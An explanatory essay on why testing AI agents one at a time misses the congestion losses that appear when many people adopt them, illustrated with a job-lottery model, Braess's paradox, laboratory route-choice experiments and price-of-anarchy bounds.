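# Why tests of single AI agents miss the congestion caused when everyone uses one

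## What a test of one agent measures and what it leaves out

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions for a user, such as applying for a job, booking a table, messaging an office or choosing a route. Developers and researchers usually test agents one at a time. They count how many tasks an agent completes, or they give it to some people but not others and compare the two groups. Both methods are per-agent evaluations, which measure how well one agent does, or how much one user gains, while everyone else's behaviour stays fixed.

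That last condition fails once an agent becomes popular. A driver whose agent finds an empty side street gets home early. If every driver's agent finds the same side street, it fills up, and all of them may get home later than before. The same can happen wherever agents compete for something with limited capacity, such as job vacancies, an official's time or a web server. So an agent can help each person who adopts it and still leave the population no better off, or worse off, and a per-agent evaluation will miss this.

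Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement to the 1970s and point out that leading companies still stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centers on a language model directing its own steps and tool use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that an agent pursues its goals with little or no human oversight. OpenAI's phrase "on your behalf" matters for congestion because each agent works for one person and nobody has asked it to look after the others.

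### Benchmarks and user trials

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of marking them. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, lists task success as the primary measure. A checker marks each task 1 or 0, and the agent's score is the average. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) covers ten such benchmarks, each with 45 to 607 tasks and published results for 12 to 101 agents. The median failure rate across those agents ranges from 27.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, to 76.7% on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce published research results. Scores like these help a buyer choose between agents, but they don't depend on how many other copies are running.

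Lassiter and Bent's survey includes a formula for scoring navigation that leaves out other travellers. For each trip that reaches its goal, the evaluator divides the length of the shortest path by the length of the path the agent took. A failed trip scores zero, and the final score is the average over all trips. If the shortest path is 100 metres, an agent that takes it scores 1, and one that travels 125 metres scores 0.8. If ten thousand agents took that shortest path at the same moment, each would still score 1, however long it queued.

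Evaluators also remove contact between agents on purpose. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, read the public documentation of ten test protocols, including WebArena (tasks on copies of websites) and OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer). Eight explicitly describe how evaluators reset the environment between runs or deliberately keep it, and the other two describe this in part. Resetting is justified because one run can change the score of another. In a test that Casheekar and Tangirala built to show this problem, two runs shared one online service, and a delayed action from the first changed the score of the second in 150 of 200 pairs. This never happened when they separated the two runs' data, or reset the service and checked it.

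Statisticians call it interference when one participant's treatment changes another participant's outcome. Interference contaminates a test meant to score one agent alone, but it is a large part of a popular booking agent's effect on the world, because the agent's users all share the same booking system.

User trials come closer to what people care about. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines them as trials that randomise people's access to an AI system and measure its effect on an outcome. The natural comparison is with the same person unaided. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, argues that an agent's product search should be judged against what the consumer could have achieved alone, and complains that much of the literature compares agents with a near-omniscient ideal instead.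 Comparison with the unaided person is a fair standard for a product, but it applies to one user at a time.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind that Alibaba ran on Taobao, its online marketplace. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 customer-service workers supervised an agent that handled standard enquiries, while 345 others answered every chat themselves. Chats were shorter in the group with the agent. Customers gave lower ratings on the kind of enquiry the agent handled, but the workers had more attention for the rest, and overall service quality hardly changed. The day after the trial ended, Alibaba began giving the agent to all of its roughly 38,000 service workers, fewer than 1% of whom had used it in the trial.

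That might matter because Alibaba pays these workers largely by the number of chats they resolve. If faster workers use the time they save to take on more chats, 302 of them can do so without anyone else noticing, but 38,000 cannot unless customers also send more enquiries. Wang and colleagues do not test for such a limit, and they could not have found it by comparing users with non-users at a single, low level of adoption.

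The *Principles and Guidelines* paper warns that existing standards for trials neglect interference. It focuses mainly on control-group participants who quietly use AI anyway, and on effects that spread between people within a team or a class. It advises evaluators to choose the unit they randomise based on how people affect one another, so when teammates affect one another, whole teams should be randomised. For an agent that competes in a labour market, that unit would be a whole labour market, and few evaluators have access to several.

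### The direct effect and the total effect

Write p for the adoption share, the fraction of a population that uses an agent, from 0 to 1. Let u₁(p) be the average outcome of users at that share and u₀(p) the average outcome of non-users. The outcome can be a chance of getting a job, minutes of travel saved, money, or anything else for which more is better. The direct effect is the difference between the two groups:

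D(p) = u₁(p) − u₀(p)

The average over everybody, users and non-users together, is

W(p) = p·u₁(p) + (1 − p)·u₀(p)

and the total effect is the difference between that average and its value when nobody uses an agent:

T(p) = W(p) − W(0)

A trial that hands the agent to a few hundred people in a large population estimates D(0), the gain of the very first users. For someone deciding whether to buy the agent today, that is the right number. The effect of universal use is T(1). When everyone is a user, W(1) is just u₁(1), and when nobody is, W(0) is just u₀(0), so

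T(1) = u₁(1) − u₀(0)

T(1) compares a user in a world where everyone uses an agent with a non-user in a world where no one does. Subtracting D(0), the effect measured in an early trial, leaves u₁(1) − u₁(0), so the trial correctly predicts the effect of universal use only if a user does as well among other users as she did alone. A benchmark score estimates neither D(0) nor T(1), because a benchmark includes no non-users and often doesn't measure the relevant outcome. For example, a checker can confirm that an agent submitted a job application correctly without checking whether the applicant got the job.

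It is tempting to think that the evaluator could just repeat the trial later, when more people have the agent. The definitions explain why this fails. Since W(p) equals u₀(p) + p·D(p), the total effect splits into two parts:

T(p) = p·D(p) + [u₀(p) − u₀(0)]

The part in brackets is the effect of the agent's spread on people who do not use it. A user trial compares users with those same people. If the agent has harmed them, its users will look better off by comparison.

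### A thousand applicants for a hundred places

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and a weighted lottery decides who gets one. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. An applicant's chance of getting a place is 100 times her weight divided by the total weight of all applicants. When nobody uses an agent, that chance is 100 × 1/1,000, or 10%.

One applicant now gets an agent that improves her application and doubles her weight. The total weight rises to 1,001 and her chance rises to 100 × 2/1,001, or just under 20%. (If the organisers drew winners one at a time without replacement, it would be about 19%, which doesn't affect the argument.) A trial on the first users would correctly find a gain of about ten percentage points.

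There are still only 100 places, so the other 999 applicants together lose the ten percentage points she gained. Each applicant's chance falls from 10% to 9.99%, which is too small a drop for any trial to detect.

If all 1,000 applicants use the agent, each has a weight of 2 and the total weight is 2,000. Each applicant's chance is then 100 × 2/2,000, or 10%, the same as when nobody used it. T(1) is therefore zero before subtracting the agent's price, compared with ten points for D(0).

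An evaluator who suspects this might repeat the trial at this stage, comparing users with a few applicants who never took up the agent. Each non-user has a weight of 1 in a pot of almost 2,000, and so a chance of about 5%, while each user has a chance of about 10%. Users still do twice as well as non-users, so anyone who read the two trials side by side would conclude that the agent still works, if somewhat less well in absolute terms. In the formula, the direct effect of plus five points is cancelled by the non-users' fall of five points, from 10% to 5%, but the late trial measures only the direct effect.

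### Why nobody gives the agent up

Suppose a place is worth £10,000 to each applicant and the agent costs £50. The first buyer gets about £1,000 worth of extra chance for her £50. Once everyone has bought the agent, the applicants have together spent £50,000 on the same 100 places at the same odds, and each is £50 poorer than if the agent did not exist. But no applicant would be better off dropping it alone, because she would save £50 and reduce her chance by five percentage points, worth £500.

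Economists call this an equilibrium, a state in which no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. It would hold even at a price of £400, where everyone would still buy and everyone would be £400 worse off. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), a theoretical paper about sellers who can set prices by hand or leave it to an AI agent, uses a looser condition called an adoption equilibrium, in which, roughly, each seller prefers the agent to manual pricing, given what the others do. The applicants meet that condition too. One would therefore expect high take-up among them, and expect users to be satisfied with how they compare with non-users, but neither is evidence that the agent has done them any good.

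The result comes from an externality, a cost or benefit that one person's action puts on others. A congestion externality is the cost a user puts on others by taking up shared capacity, which is the number of participants a resource can serve at once. The lottery has 100 places for 1,000 applicants, a capacity ratio (C/N) of 0.1. The first user's decision to use the agent costs the other applicants about £1,000 in total, and she pays none of it. If she had to pay it, the agent would cost her £1,050 for a gain of £1,000, and she would not use it.

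Congestion can occur even when no agent is faulty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related problem, the "agent-system evaluation gap", in which agents that each pass their own tests still fail together as they interact over time. It recommends testing the whole system. The lottery is a simpler case, because every agent does exactly what its user wanted, but the remedy is similar. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, recommend testing populations whenever agents share a resource. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, found few evaluations of how agents perform alongside other agents. They argue that more are needed because even a slight difference between how people and agents behave can grow large in equilibrium.

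### When the gain lasts and when it does not

The lottery gives such a stark answer because the number of places is fixed. In reality, employers might hire more people if applications described them better, or fewer if staff couldn't get through all the applications. The table keeps the 1,000 applicants and the agent that doubles an applicant's weight, ignores the agent's price, and changes only the number of places employers fill once everyone uses the agent.

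| Places filled under universal use | Each user's chance | Total effect, T(1) | Early trial, D(0) | Late trial, D(1) | The first user's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | +10 points | +10 points | +10 points | persists |
| 150 | 15% | +5 points | +10 points | +7.5 points | shrinks |
| 100 | 10% | 0 | +10 points | +5 points | vanishes |
| 80 | 8% | −2 points | +10 points | +4 points | reverses |

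The early trial's result is the same in all four rows, and the late trial's is positive in all four, including the row where universal use leaves everyone with a worse chance than they had at the start.

Many uses of an agent cause no congestion. If the agent writes a small program for its user, or works out why her sink is leaking, a neighbour can do the same without taking anything from her, because they aren't drawing on a shared, limited resource. In other cases the resource is limited but the limit grows with use, as when a company adds servers to handle more requests. The first user's gain can then last even when everyone uses the agent, much as it does in the top row. Applicants in a contest can also keep some of the benefit. Suppose the £50 agent also spares each applicant an afternoon of form-filling that she would have paid £80 to avoid. Once everyone uses it, the odds return to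 10%, but each applicant is still £30 better off, because saving one applicant's afternoon takes nothing from the others.

Mass use can help people more than a trial would suggest. Hadfield and Koh observe that an agent's value to one buyer depends on which agents other buyers have. Agents of one type may work better with their own kind, just as a telephone becomes more useful as more people own one, and in that case T(1) exceeds D(0). They also discuss a model in which agents that carry out their users' wishes imperfectly push market prices down, by enough to leave consumers better off even after counting the agents' mistakes. Because non-users also benefit from the lower prices, a trial that compares users with non-users would understate the benefit. Hadfield and Koh warn, however, that a firm could exploit agents' ability to work well with their own kind by selling competing shops agents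 that are good at keeping prices high together.

### What economists expect from mass adoption

The fullest economic treatment of these gains and losses is *The Coasean Singularity?* by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, a chapter for a handbook on the economics of advanced AI. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that transaction costs, the costs of finding prices, negotiating and enforcing contracts, determine much of how people organise an economy. Agents could do that work very cheaply. But the chapter warns that even where adopting an agent is rational for each consumer and each firm, "the equilibrium outcomes may be suboptimal". This is more likely if agents impose externalities on one another, if they don't quite pursue what their users want, or if some parties know things that others do not. Congestion falls under the first of these conditions and can cause harm without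 the other two.

Their example is the job application. With an agent, a tailored cover letter takes almost no effort to write, so employers receive a flood of them, spend more on screening and find it harder to pick the right person. In the lottery, applicants merely cancelled one another out, but here the employers lose as well.

They also list many benefits, some of which should survive mass adoption better than others. Many people sign phone contracts that don't suit the way they use their phones, and the phone companies profit from it. An agent that picks the right contract fixes this, and it works as well for the millionth customer as for the first. The benefit of easier search should grow as more people use agents, because as agents steer more spending towards better products, producers get a clearer picture of what people want and more reason to make it. Another benefit looks less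 likely to last. Agents have endless patience, so they can open many negotiations at once and start them early, for instance by haggling in January 2026 over rentals for the summer of 2027. The first family to do this may get the pick of the houses. If every family does it, they all haggle earlier over the same number of houses near the beach.

Some benefits of agents exist only when many people use them. Economists have known since 1962 of a procedure, deferred acceptance, that matches two sides of a market so that no two parties would both prefer each other to the partners they got. It requires each participant to rank a great many options, which most people will not do. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could produce the rankings by talking with their users. But even a careful ranking gains a user nothing unless the market uses such a procedure, so a trial at low adoption would measure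 this benefit as zero.

To reduce the harms, they mainly propose changing the rules of the market. Platforms could charge people for each post, or set other limits on actions that agents have made too easy. They cite a feature from Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, which lets site owners charge agents for crawling their pages. The reasoning goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou and is the same as in the £1,050 calculation above. A user who has to pay for the costs she imposes on others will take them into account.

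The chapter argues from economic theory and, by its own account, predates the kind of agents it considers. It measures neither D nor T, and it treats the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. Answering that question requires observations at more than one adoption share, which is why economists studying other programmes have run trials that vary the share from place to place.

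## Braess's paradox, where a new option slows everyone down

When all 1,000 applicants in the lottery used the agent, their odds returned to what they had been at the start. Drivers who share a road network can end up worse off than they started. A new road that is free to use and faster than the old ones can lengthen every driver's journey, even if the number of drivers stays the same. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published an example in 1968, and traffic engineers now call the effect Braess's paradox. An AI agent can produce the same effect on existing roads by telling its users about a quicker route.

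### Four thousand drivers and a shortcut

*Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a page from HEGL, a mathematics lab at Heidelberg University, describes a common version of the example. In it, 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same destination by one of two routes. The northern route begins with a narrow road and ends with a motorway, and the southern route has them in the opposite order. A narrow road takes x/100 minutes when x drivers use it. A motorway takes 45 minutes however many drivers use it.

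The drivers split evenly between the two routes. Each narrow road takes 20 minutes with 2,000 cars on it, so every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. If more drivers chose one route, it would become slower than the other and some of them would switch back.

Now the city opens a shortcut that takes no time to drive, from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and avoids the motorways. Her journey takes 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes, which is 25 minutes less than before, ignoring the hundredth of a minute she adds to the second road.

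The other drivers do best to copy her, whatever everyone else does, because a narrow road takes 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it, while a motorway takes 45. But when they all take the shortcut, each journey lasts 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. Going back to one of the old routes would take a driver 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody goes back. If they all agreed to ignore the shortcut, their journeys would take 65 minutes again, but any one driver could then save 25 minutes by breaking the agreement.

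Suppose that only people with an AI agent know about the shortcut, and that a share p of the drivers has one. The non-users split evenly between the old routes. Each narrow road then carries 2,000(1 + p) cars and takes 20(1 + p) minutes. A user drives on both narrow roads and needs 40(1 + p) minutes, while a non-user needs 65 + 20p. Measured in minutes saved, the direct and total effects are

D(p) = 25 − 20p

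T(p) = 5p − 20p²

| Adoption share, p | User's journey | Non-user's journey | Direct effect, D(p) | Total effect, T(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 40 min | 65 min | +25 min | 0 |
| 12.5% | 45 min | 67.5 min | +22.5 min | +0.3 min |
| 25% | 50 min | 70 min | +20 min | 0 |
| 50% | 60 min | 75 min | +15 min | −2.5 min |
| 62.5% | 65 min | 77.5 min | +12.5 min | −4.7 min |
| 100% | 80 min | 85 min | +5 min | −15 min |

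An early trial would find D(0), a saving of 25 minutes, and a late one would find D(1), a saving of 5 minutes, but the effect of universal use, T(1), is a loss of 15 minutes for everyone. Average travel time rises above its original level once more than a quarter of drivers have the agent, but users remain better off than before it existed until adoption reaches 62.5%. Up to that point only non-users are worse off, and they may not know why the narrow roads have filled up.

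The shortcut saves the average driver at most about 19 seconds, when only 500 of the 4,000 drivers use it.

### When the paradox appears

Whether the shortcut slows everyone down depends on how many people are driving. With 2,000 drivers instead of 4,000, the old routes take 55 minutes and the first driver on the shortcut takes 20. Once everyone uses it, the trip takes 40 minutes, which still saves each driver 15. An early trial would find a saving of 35 minutes in this quieter city and 25 in the busier one. An evaluator couldn't tell from those two results that universal use shortens trips in the quieter city and lengthens them in the busier one.

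In this network, the shortcut starts to slow drivers down when there are more than 3,000 of them. Above 4,500, a narrow road carrying every car would be slower than the motorway, so some drivers return to the old routes. At 9,000, the shortcut no longer saves anyone time, so nobody uses it and it does no harm. The same shortcut could therefore shorten trips at six in the morning, when few people are driving, but lengthen them by eight as traffic builds.

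Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, describe a similar range for Braess's original example. With demand of six vehicles per unit of time, the new link raised each traveller's journey time from 83 to 92. Pas and Principio showed in 1997 that the link slows travellers only when demand is between 2.58 and 8.89. It helps when demand is lower and goes unused when demand is higher. Anna Nagurney later proved that a large enough rise in demand will remove the paradox from any network.

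Whether Braess's paradox can occur also depends on the shape of the network. Engineers call a network series-parallel if they can build it from single roads by joining pieces end to end or side by side. Milchtaich proved in 2006 that the paradox cannot occur in such a network. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues explain in *Informational Braess' Paradox* (2016) that in every other network, some travel times produce it. The 4,000-driver network was series-parallel until the city added the shortcut across the middle. Nagurney and Nagurney cite a 1984 result that a new route never causes the paradox if it shares no road with any existing route. The paradox can arise when a new option lets people combine stretches of road that others already use.

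These conditions don't make the paradox rare. Steinberg and Zangwill concluded in 1983 that, under reasonable assumptions, a new link is about as likely to cause it as not. Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, cite a later proof that large random networks almost certainly contain roads whose removal would speed up traffic. Both results concern mathematical models. Reports that traffic improved after cities closed streets are separate and messier evidence.

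Finally, the paradox requires people to choose for themselves. A controller who directed all the traffic could leave a new road empty, so she would never let it slow the average journey. A company whose agents guide every driver could also keep the average down, but would find it hard to continue doing so if it had to compete for customers. In the 4,000-driver network, it would minimize the average journey time by sending 500 customers over the shortcut, at 45 minutes each, and leaving the other 3,500 with journeys of 67.5 minutes. A rival could then offer any of those 3,500 an agent that saves them more than 20 minutes by using the shortcut.

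Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Games with Rational and Herding Players*, model a population in which some travellers pick the best route and the rest copy the majority. A new link can make the whole network more efficient if someone can steer the copiers. Otherwise the link may do harm, and in their example it is harmful under a wider range of conditions than the classical theory predicts.

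### When people who know more routes do worse

Agents mostly tell their users about roads that already exist. Acemoglu and colleagues modelled this case with satellite navigation in mind. Each group of drivers in their model knows some of the roads and can use only those. An "informational Braess' paradox" occurs when learning about more roads makes one group's own journeys longer, while everyone else's knowledge stays the same. This is the closest formal match to an agent that knows more options than its user.

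One of their examples shows how this happens. Scaled up to 4,250 commuters, it has a direct road into the city and an indirect route through a halfway town. The direct road takes x/100 minutes, where x is the number of drivers on the road. To reach the town, drivers can take a valley road (x/200 minutes) or a hill road (7.5 + x/100 minutes). From the town to the city, they can take a lane (x/75 minutes) or a motorway (always 20 minutes).

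One group of 3,250 commuters knows the direct road, the hill road and the lane. Another group of 1,000 knows the direct road, the valley road and the motorway. In equilibrium, 2,500 of the larger group take the direct road and 750 take the hill road and the lane, while everyone in the smaller group takes the valley road and the motorway. Every journey takes 25 minutes.

An agent now tells the larger group about the valley road. The first commuter to combine it with the lane needs 5 + 10 = 15 minutes and saves 10. Others follow until 1,500 of them are doing it, when the valley road takes 7.5 minutes and the lane 20. The smaller group leaves the crowded valley road for the direct road, where 1,750 of the larger group still travel. With 2,750 cars on it, the direct road takes 27.5 minutes, as does every other route. Although the agent's information was accurate, everyone in the larger group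 now travels for two and a half minutes longer than before.

The smaller group loses the same amount, so both groups were better off when each knew only part of the map. An evaluator who compared the two groups would find no difference between them before or after the change. Giving the smaller group the full map as well would not help, because every route through the network already takes 27.5 minutes.

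This network is series-parallel, so the classic paradox can't occur in it. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the informational version is impossible only in a smaller class, "series of linearly independent" networks. These consist of linearly independent networks joined end to end, where a network is linearly independent if each route includes at least one road that no other route uses. Without the direct road, the commuters' network would belong to this class, since it would consist of two simple choices, one after the other. If everyone else already has the full map, giving it to the last group can't slow that group down in any series-parallel network.

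The guarantee protects only the people who receive the information, and other drivers can still lose. Outside the safe class, the theorem shows only that some set of travel times produces the paradox, not that ordinary travel times do. Acemoglu and colleagues think few real road networks belong to the safe class, and conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice.

Some experimental evidence suggests that information received during a journey can make a network perform worse than no information at all. *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* tested this in a paid route-choice game with 12 groups of 12 people and found a significant effect in 11 of the groups.

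### What people did in the laboratory

Theory predicts that people will keep taking the shortcut even as it costs them money. Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested this with groups of 18. Their network had the same shape as the 4,000-driver one. The two congestible links each cost a player 10 points for every person using them, and the other two each cost a flat 210. Without the shortcut, nine players take each route and pay 90 + 210 = 300 points. The first player to take the shortcut would pay only 190, but all 18 should end up taking it and paying 180 + 180 = 360.

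*Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo, Rapoport and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which players received 420 points a round and kept whatever they didn't spend on travel. The predicted earnings were 120 points a round without the shortcut and 60 with it. Three groups played 40 rounds without the shortcut and then 40 with it, and three played in the opposite order. The order made no difference. Use of the shortcut grew slowly, averaging 14.8 of the 18 players over the 40 rounds, but by the fortieth round every player in all six groups was taking it.

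Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 students in Japan. After 40 rounds on the basic network, they showed the players the new link and asked which network they would prefer to play next. In the control groups, 20 of 36 chose the one with the link. The players then spent 40 rounds on the network with the link, and their average earnings fell from about 96 points a round to 47. When the experimenters asked again, only one of the 36 still wanted the link. All 144 players had earned less with the link than without it. The experimenters then removed the link, and earnings returned to about 96.

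These players understood that the link was bad for them, but most kept using it because, while it existed, using it was still each player's best choice. Asking an agent's users whether they would prefer that nobody had one might reveal a similar loss. However, the students could answer the equivalent question about the link well only after they had played both with and without it. Before then, more than half of the control players answered it incorrectly.

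The result also holds in larger networks. Gisches and Rapoport gave ten groups of 18 students a network with four routes. Adding two free links creates two more routes and raises each traveller's equilibrium cost from 190 to 240. In half the groups, students saw everyone's choices after each round, while in the others each student saw only the traffic on the roads they had used. Route choices moved towards the equilibrium in both conditions, so people don't need to see everyone's choices to end up worse off.

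Gisches and Rapoport count several experiments, including the Japanese one, in which support for the paradox was statistically significant but weaker. Adding a link can also do more harm than it does in the standard network. Mark, Seale and colleagues, in *The Braess Paradox and Coordination Failure in Directed Networks with Mixed Externalities*, studied a network in which extra users raise the cost of some links and lower the cost of others. In nine of ten sessions the players found the best arrangement on the basic network. After the experimenters added a link, many players switched to a new route, and the average cost of travel rose by 37%.

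### Language models and other learning agents

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, put language models in Rapoport's two networks. Each group of 18 agents, running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played 40 rounds. A language model has no memory of earlier rounds except what its prompt contains, so the experimenters had to decide how to describe the history. The prompt contained either the full transcript or a summary, showed either everyone's choices or only the agent's own, and reported either the agent's payoff or its regret, meaning how many more points the best route would have earned it, given what the others did. They tested all eight combinations.

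The table gives the average number of agents, out of 18, that took the shortcut. In equilibrium all 18 do.

| What the agent saw | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices, payoff | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Own choices, payoff | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Everyone's choices, regret | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Own choices, regret | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Agents given a short summary of their own choices and regrets came closer to the equilibrium than Rapoport's human players had. Most agents given a full transcript of everyone's choices and payoffs stayed off the shortcut. The model was the same in every case, so a developer's decision about how to store an agent's history could determine whether a population of those agents is slowed down by the shortcut.

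The summaries improved the agents' decisions by the usual standard, reducing their regret. In the network without the shortcut, they also raised earnings a good deal. Agents with full transcripts tended to crowd onto one road there, leaving only about 15% on the other, compared with about 40% for agents with summaries and 50% in equilibrium. But in the network with the shortcut, the summaries generally lowered earnings. A developer who tested one agent at a time would see better choices in both networks but could not tell that those choices reduced the group's earnings in one of them.

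GPT-4o is now an old model, and Goodyear and colleagues left newer reasoning models for later work, partly because of the cost. A stronger model would probably find the best route more reliably, whatever the format of its history. That would make the paradox more likely in this network, but these results don't establish it.

An average can also hide who is delayed. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) simulated a Braess network with two starting points and 100 agents at each. The agents were simple trial-and-error learners, not language models. Each estimated the travel time of every route and updated its estimates after each trip. In equilibrium, adding a link that takes no time to cross raises total travel time from 300 to 400.

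When both groups learned at the same speed, the total settled between those two figures and neither group did consistently worse. When one group learned faster, the slower learners had longer journeys, and their disadvantage lasted through the 10,000 steps of the simulation. It was greatest when one group learned five times as fast. The total barely depended on the difference in speed, so reporting only the population's average would have hidden the slower group's disadvantage. Michailidis and colleagues treat learning speed as a stand-in for money, time and access to information. A similar pattern might appear if richer people can buy agents that adapt sooner, though the simulation didn't test this.

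The same paper includes a case in which new links help. In a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro, adding the North–South line, which opened in 2018, lowers the total cost at equilibrium from 9,700 to 7,349. Adding a further, hypothetical line lowers it to 6,648. The gap between the two groups of passengers also narrows. With the hypothetical line, though, unequal learning speeds sometimes kept the agents from reaching the better equilibrium.

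### A similar result without congestion

Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, use the name for a different mechanism. In their model, people with questions choose between a chatbot and a human forum such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another. The forum becomes more useful as more people take part. The chatbot is better than the forum just after training but goes out of date until its owner trains it again. As people leave for the chatbot, the forum gets worse, so the owner can keep its customers without paying for much training because they no longer have a good forum to return to. In one example, the owner trains the chatbot only once. Users' total benefit is higher than it would have been without the chatbot for about six rounds, and lower after that. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that the owner's most profitable training schedule can also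 leave users worse off, though it does not in this example.

As on the roads, each person makes a sensible choice and the population ends up worse off. But here, people who switch to the chatbot harm those who stay on the forum by leaving it with too few participants. An extra user does not slow the chatbot down, so adding capacity would not help. Taitler and Ben-Porat propose that a regulator limit how long the chatbot's owner may go between training runs.

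## How much is lost when each user takes the best route for themselves

When all 4,000 drivers learned of the shortcut, their journeys went from 65 minutes to 80. Computer scientists measure losses like this with the price of anarchy. For traffic, this is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total possible. A value of 1 means that drivers choosing for themselves do as well as they would under a perfect planner, while 1.5 means that they spend 50% more time travelling than they need to.

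The economist Arthur Pigou published the standard example in 1920. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) describes a large population traveling between two places joined by two roads. The long road always takes one hour. The short road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it. Even with everyone on it, the short road takes no longer than the long one, so everyone uses it and travels for an hour.

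A planner could do better. If a fraction x of the drivers takes the short road, the average cost is

x·x + (1 − x)·1 = 1 − x + x²

The average travel time is lowest, at 3/4, when x is 1/2. Half the drivers still have a travel time of 1 and the other half now have a travel time of 1/2, so no driver is worse off. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

Drivers don't find this split by themselves because each considers only her own delay. A driver who joins the short road has a delay of x and also slows down the fraction x already there, so she adds 2x to the population's total delay. Once more than half the drivers are on the short road, 2x exceeds the delay on the long road, and each additional driver delays the others by more time than she saves.

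### Why the loss is at most a third when delays are linear

*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proved that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any network with linear delays. A delay is linear if it has the form ax + b, where x is the traffic on the road and a and b are constants of zero or more. The theorem also assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. It holds for networks of any size and shape, so a city with such roads can't have a higher price of anarchy than Pigou's two-road network.

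Their proof starts from the equilibrium and removes half the traffic from every road. On a road with delay ax + b, an extra driver adds ax + b of delay for herself and ax for the others, or 2ax + b in total. With half the traffic gone, that sum is 2a(x/2) + b = ax + b, which is the road's delay at equilibrium. At equilibrium, all the routes in use are equally slow and no unused route is faster. So moving a driver to another route in the halved traffic cannot lower the total delay, which must therefore be the lowest possible for half the drivers. This total is at least a quarter of the equilibrium total, because half as many drivers face delays at least half as long.

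The planner then puts the other drivers back in the way that adds the least total travel time. Each extra driver adds more to the total as the roads fill up, so each one adds at least the time of an equilibrium journey. Together they add at least half the equilibrium total. The lowest possible total is therefore at least 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 of the equilibrium total, so the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible one.

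The 4,000 drivers have the lowest average travel time, about 64.7 minutes, when 500 of them take the shortcut. At equilibrium they average 80 minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 1.24. With 4,500 drivers, the lowest average would be 67.5 minutes and the equilibrium average 90, a ratio of exactly 4/3.

### When the loss can be larger

The limit rises to 5/2 when there are so few drivers that each one noticeably affects the traffic. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) discusses a network with four drivers that reaches this limit. It can be drawn with three towns, A, B and C. One driver goes from A to B, one from A to C, one from B to C and one from C to B. The direct road for each of these trips takes as many hours to drive as there are cars on it, and the roads back to A take no time.

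If they all drive direct, each journey takes an hour, for a total of four hours. If they all go through the third town instead, the two roads out of A carry two cars each, so the two drivers who start at A need three hours each and the other two need two hours each, for a total of ten. This is also an equilibrium, because any driver who switched to the direct road alone would take just as long. The difference between small and large populations disappears as the number of drivers grows.

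Selfish routing does more harm when delays rise more steeply with traffic, even in large populations. Suppose the travel time on the short road in Pigou's example is x raised to some power p. It is still 1 when the road is full, so everyone still takes it. But when p is large, a planner can make the road much faster by moving a few drivers off it.

| Cost of the short road | Share on it in the best split | Best average cost | Price of anarchy |
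|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50% | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| x² | 58% | 0.62 | 1.63 |
| x³ | 63% | 0.53 | 1.90 |
| x⁴ | 67% | 0.47 | 2.15 |
| x¹⁰ | 79% | 0.28 | 3.51 |

The ratio grows without limit as p increases. Roughgarden proved that for each power p, these two roads are again the worst case, even if the delay also includes lower powers of x, as long as no coefficient is negative. The row for x⁴ matters most in practice, because traffic engineers commonly assume that delay rises with the fourth power of traffic.

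The loss can be even greater when requests wait in queues. In a standard model of a server, the average wait is 1/(u − x), where u is the number of requests the server can handle per minute and x is the number that arrive, so the wait grows without limit as x approaches u. Roughgarden's upper bound on the price of anarchy depends on how close total traffic comes to the capacity of the smallest server. The bound is about 1.21 if traffic never exceeds half that capacity, about 2.1 at 90%, and 5.5 at 99%. For agents that all send requests to the same few websites or offices, spare capacity may therefore matter more than how considerately each agent behaves.

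Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that if delays never fall as traffic rises, selfish drivers spend no more time in total than twice as many drivers would under a perfect planner. To see why, suppose no road could be faster than it is at equilibrium. Twice as many drivers would then need at least twice the equilibrium total. This assumption adds at most one equilibrium total to the actual travel time of any arrangement, so the actual total for twice as many drivers must be at least the equilibrium total.

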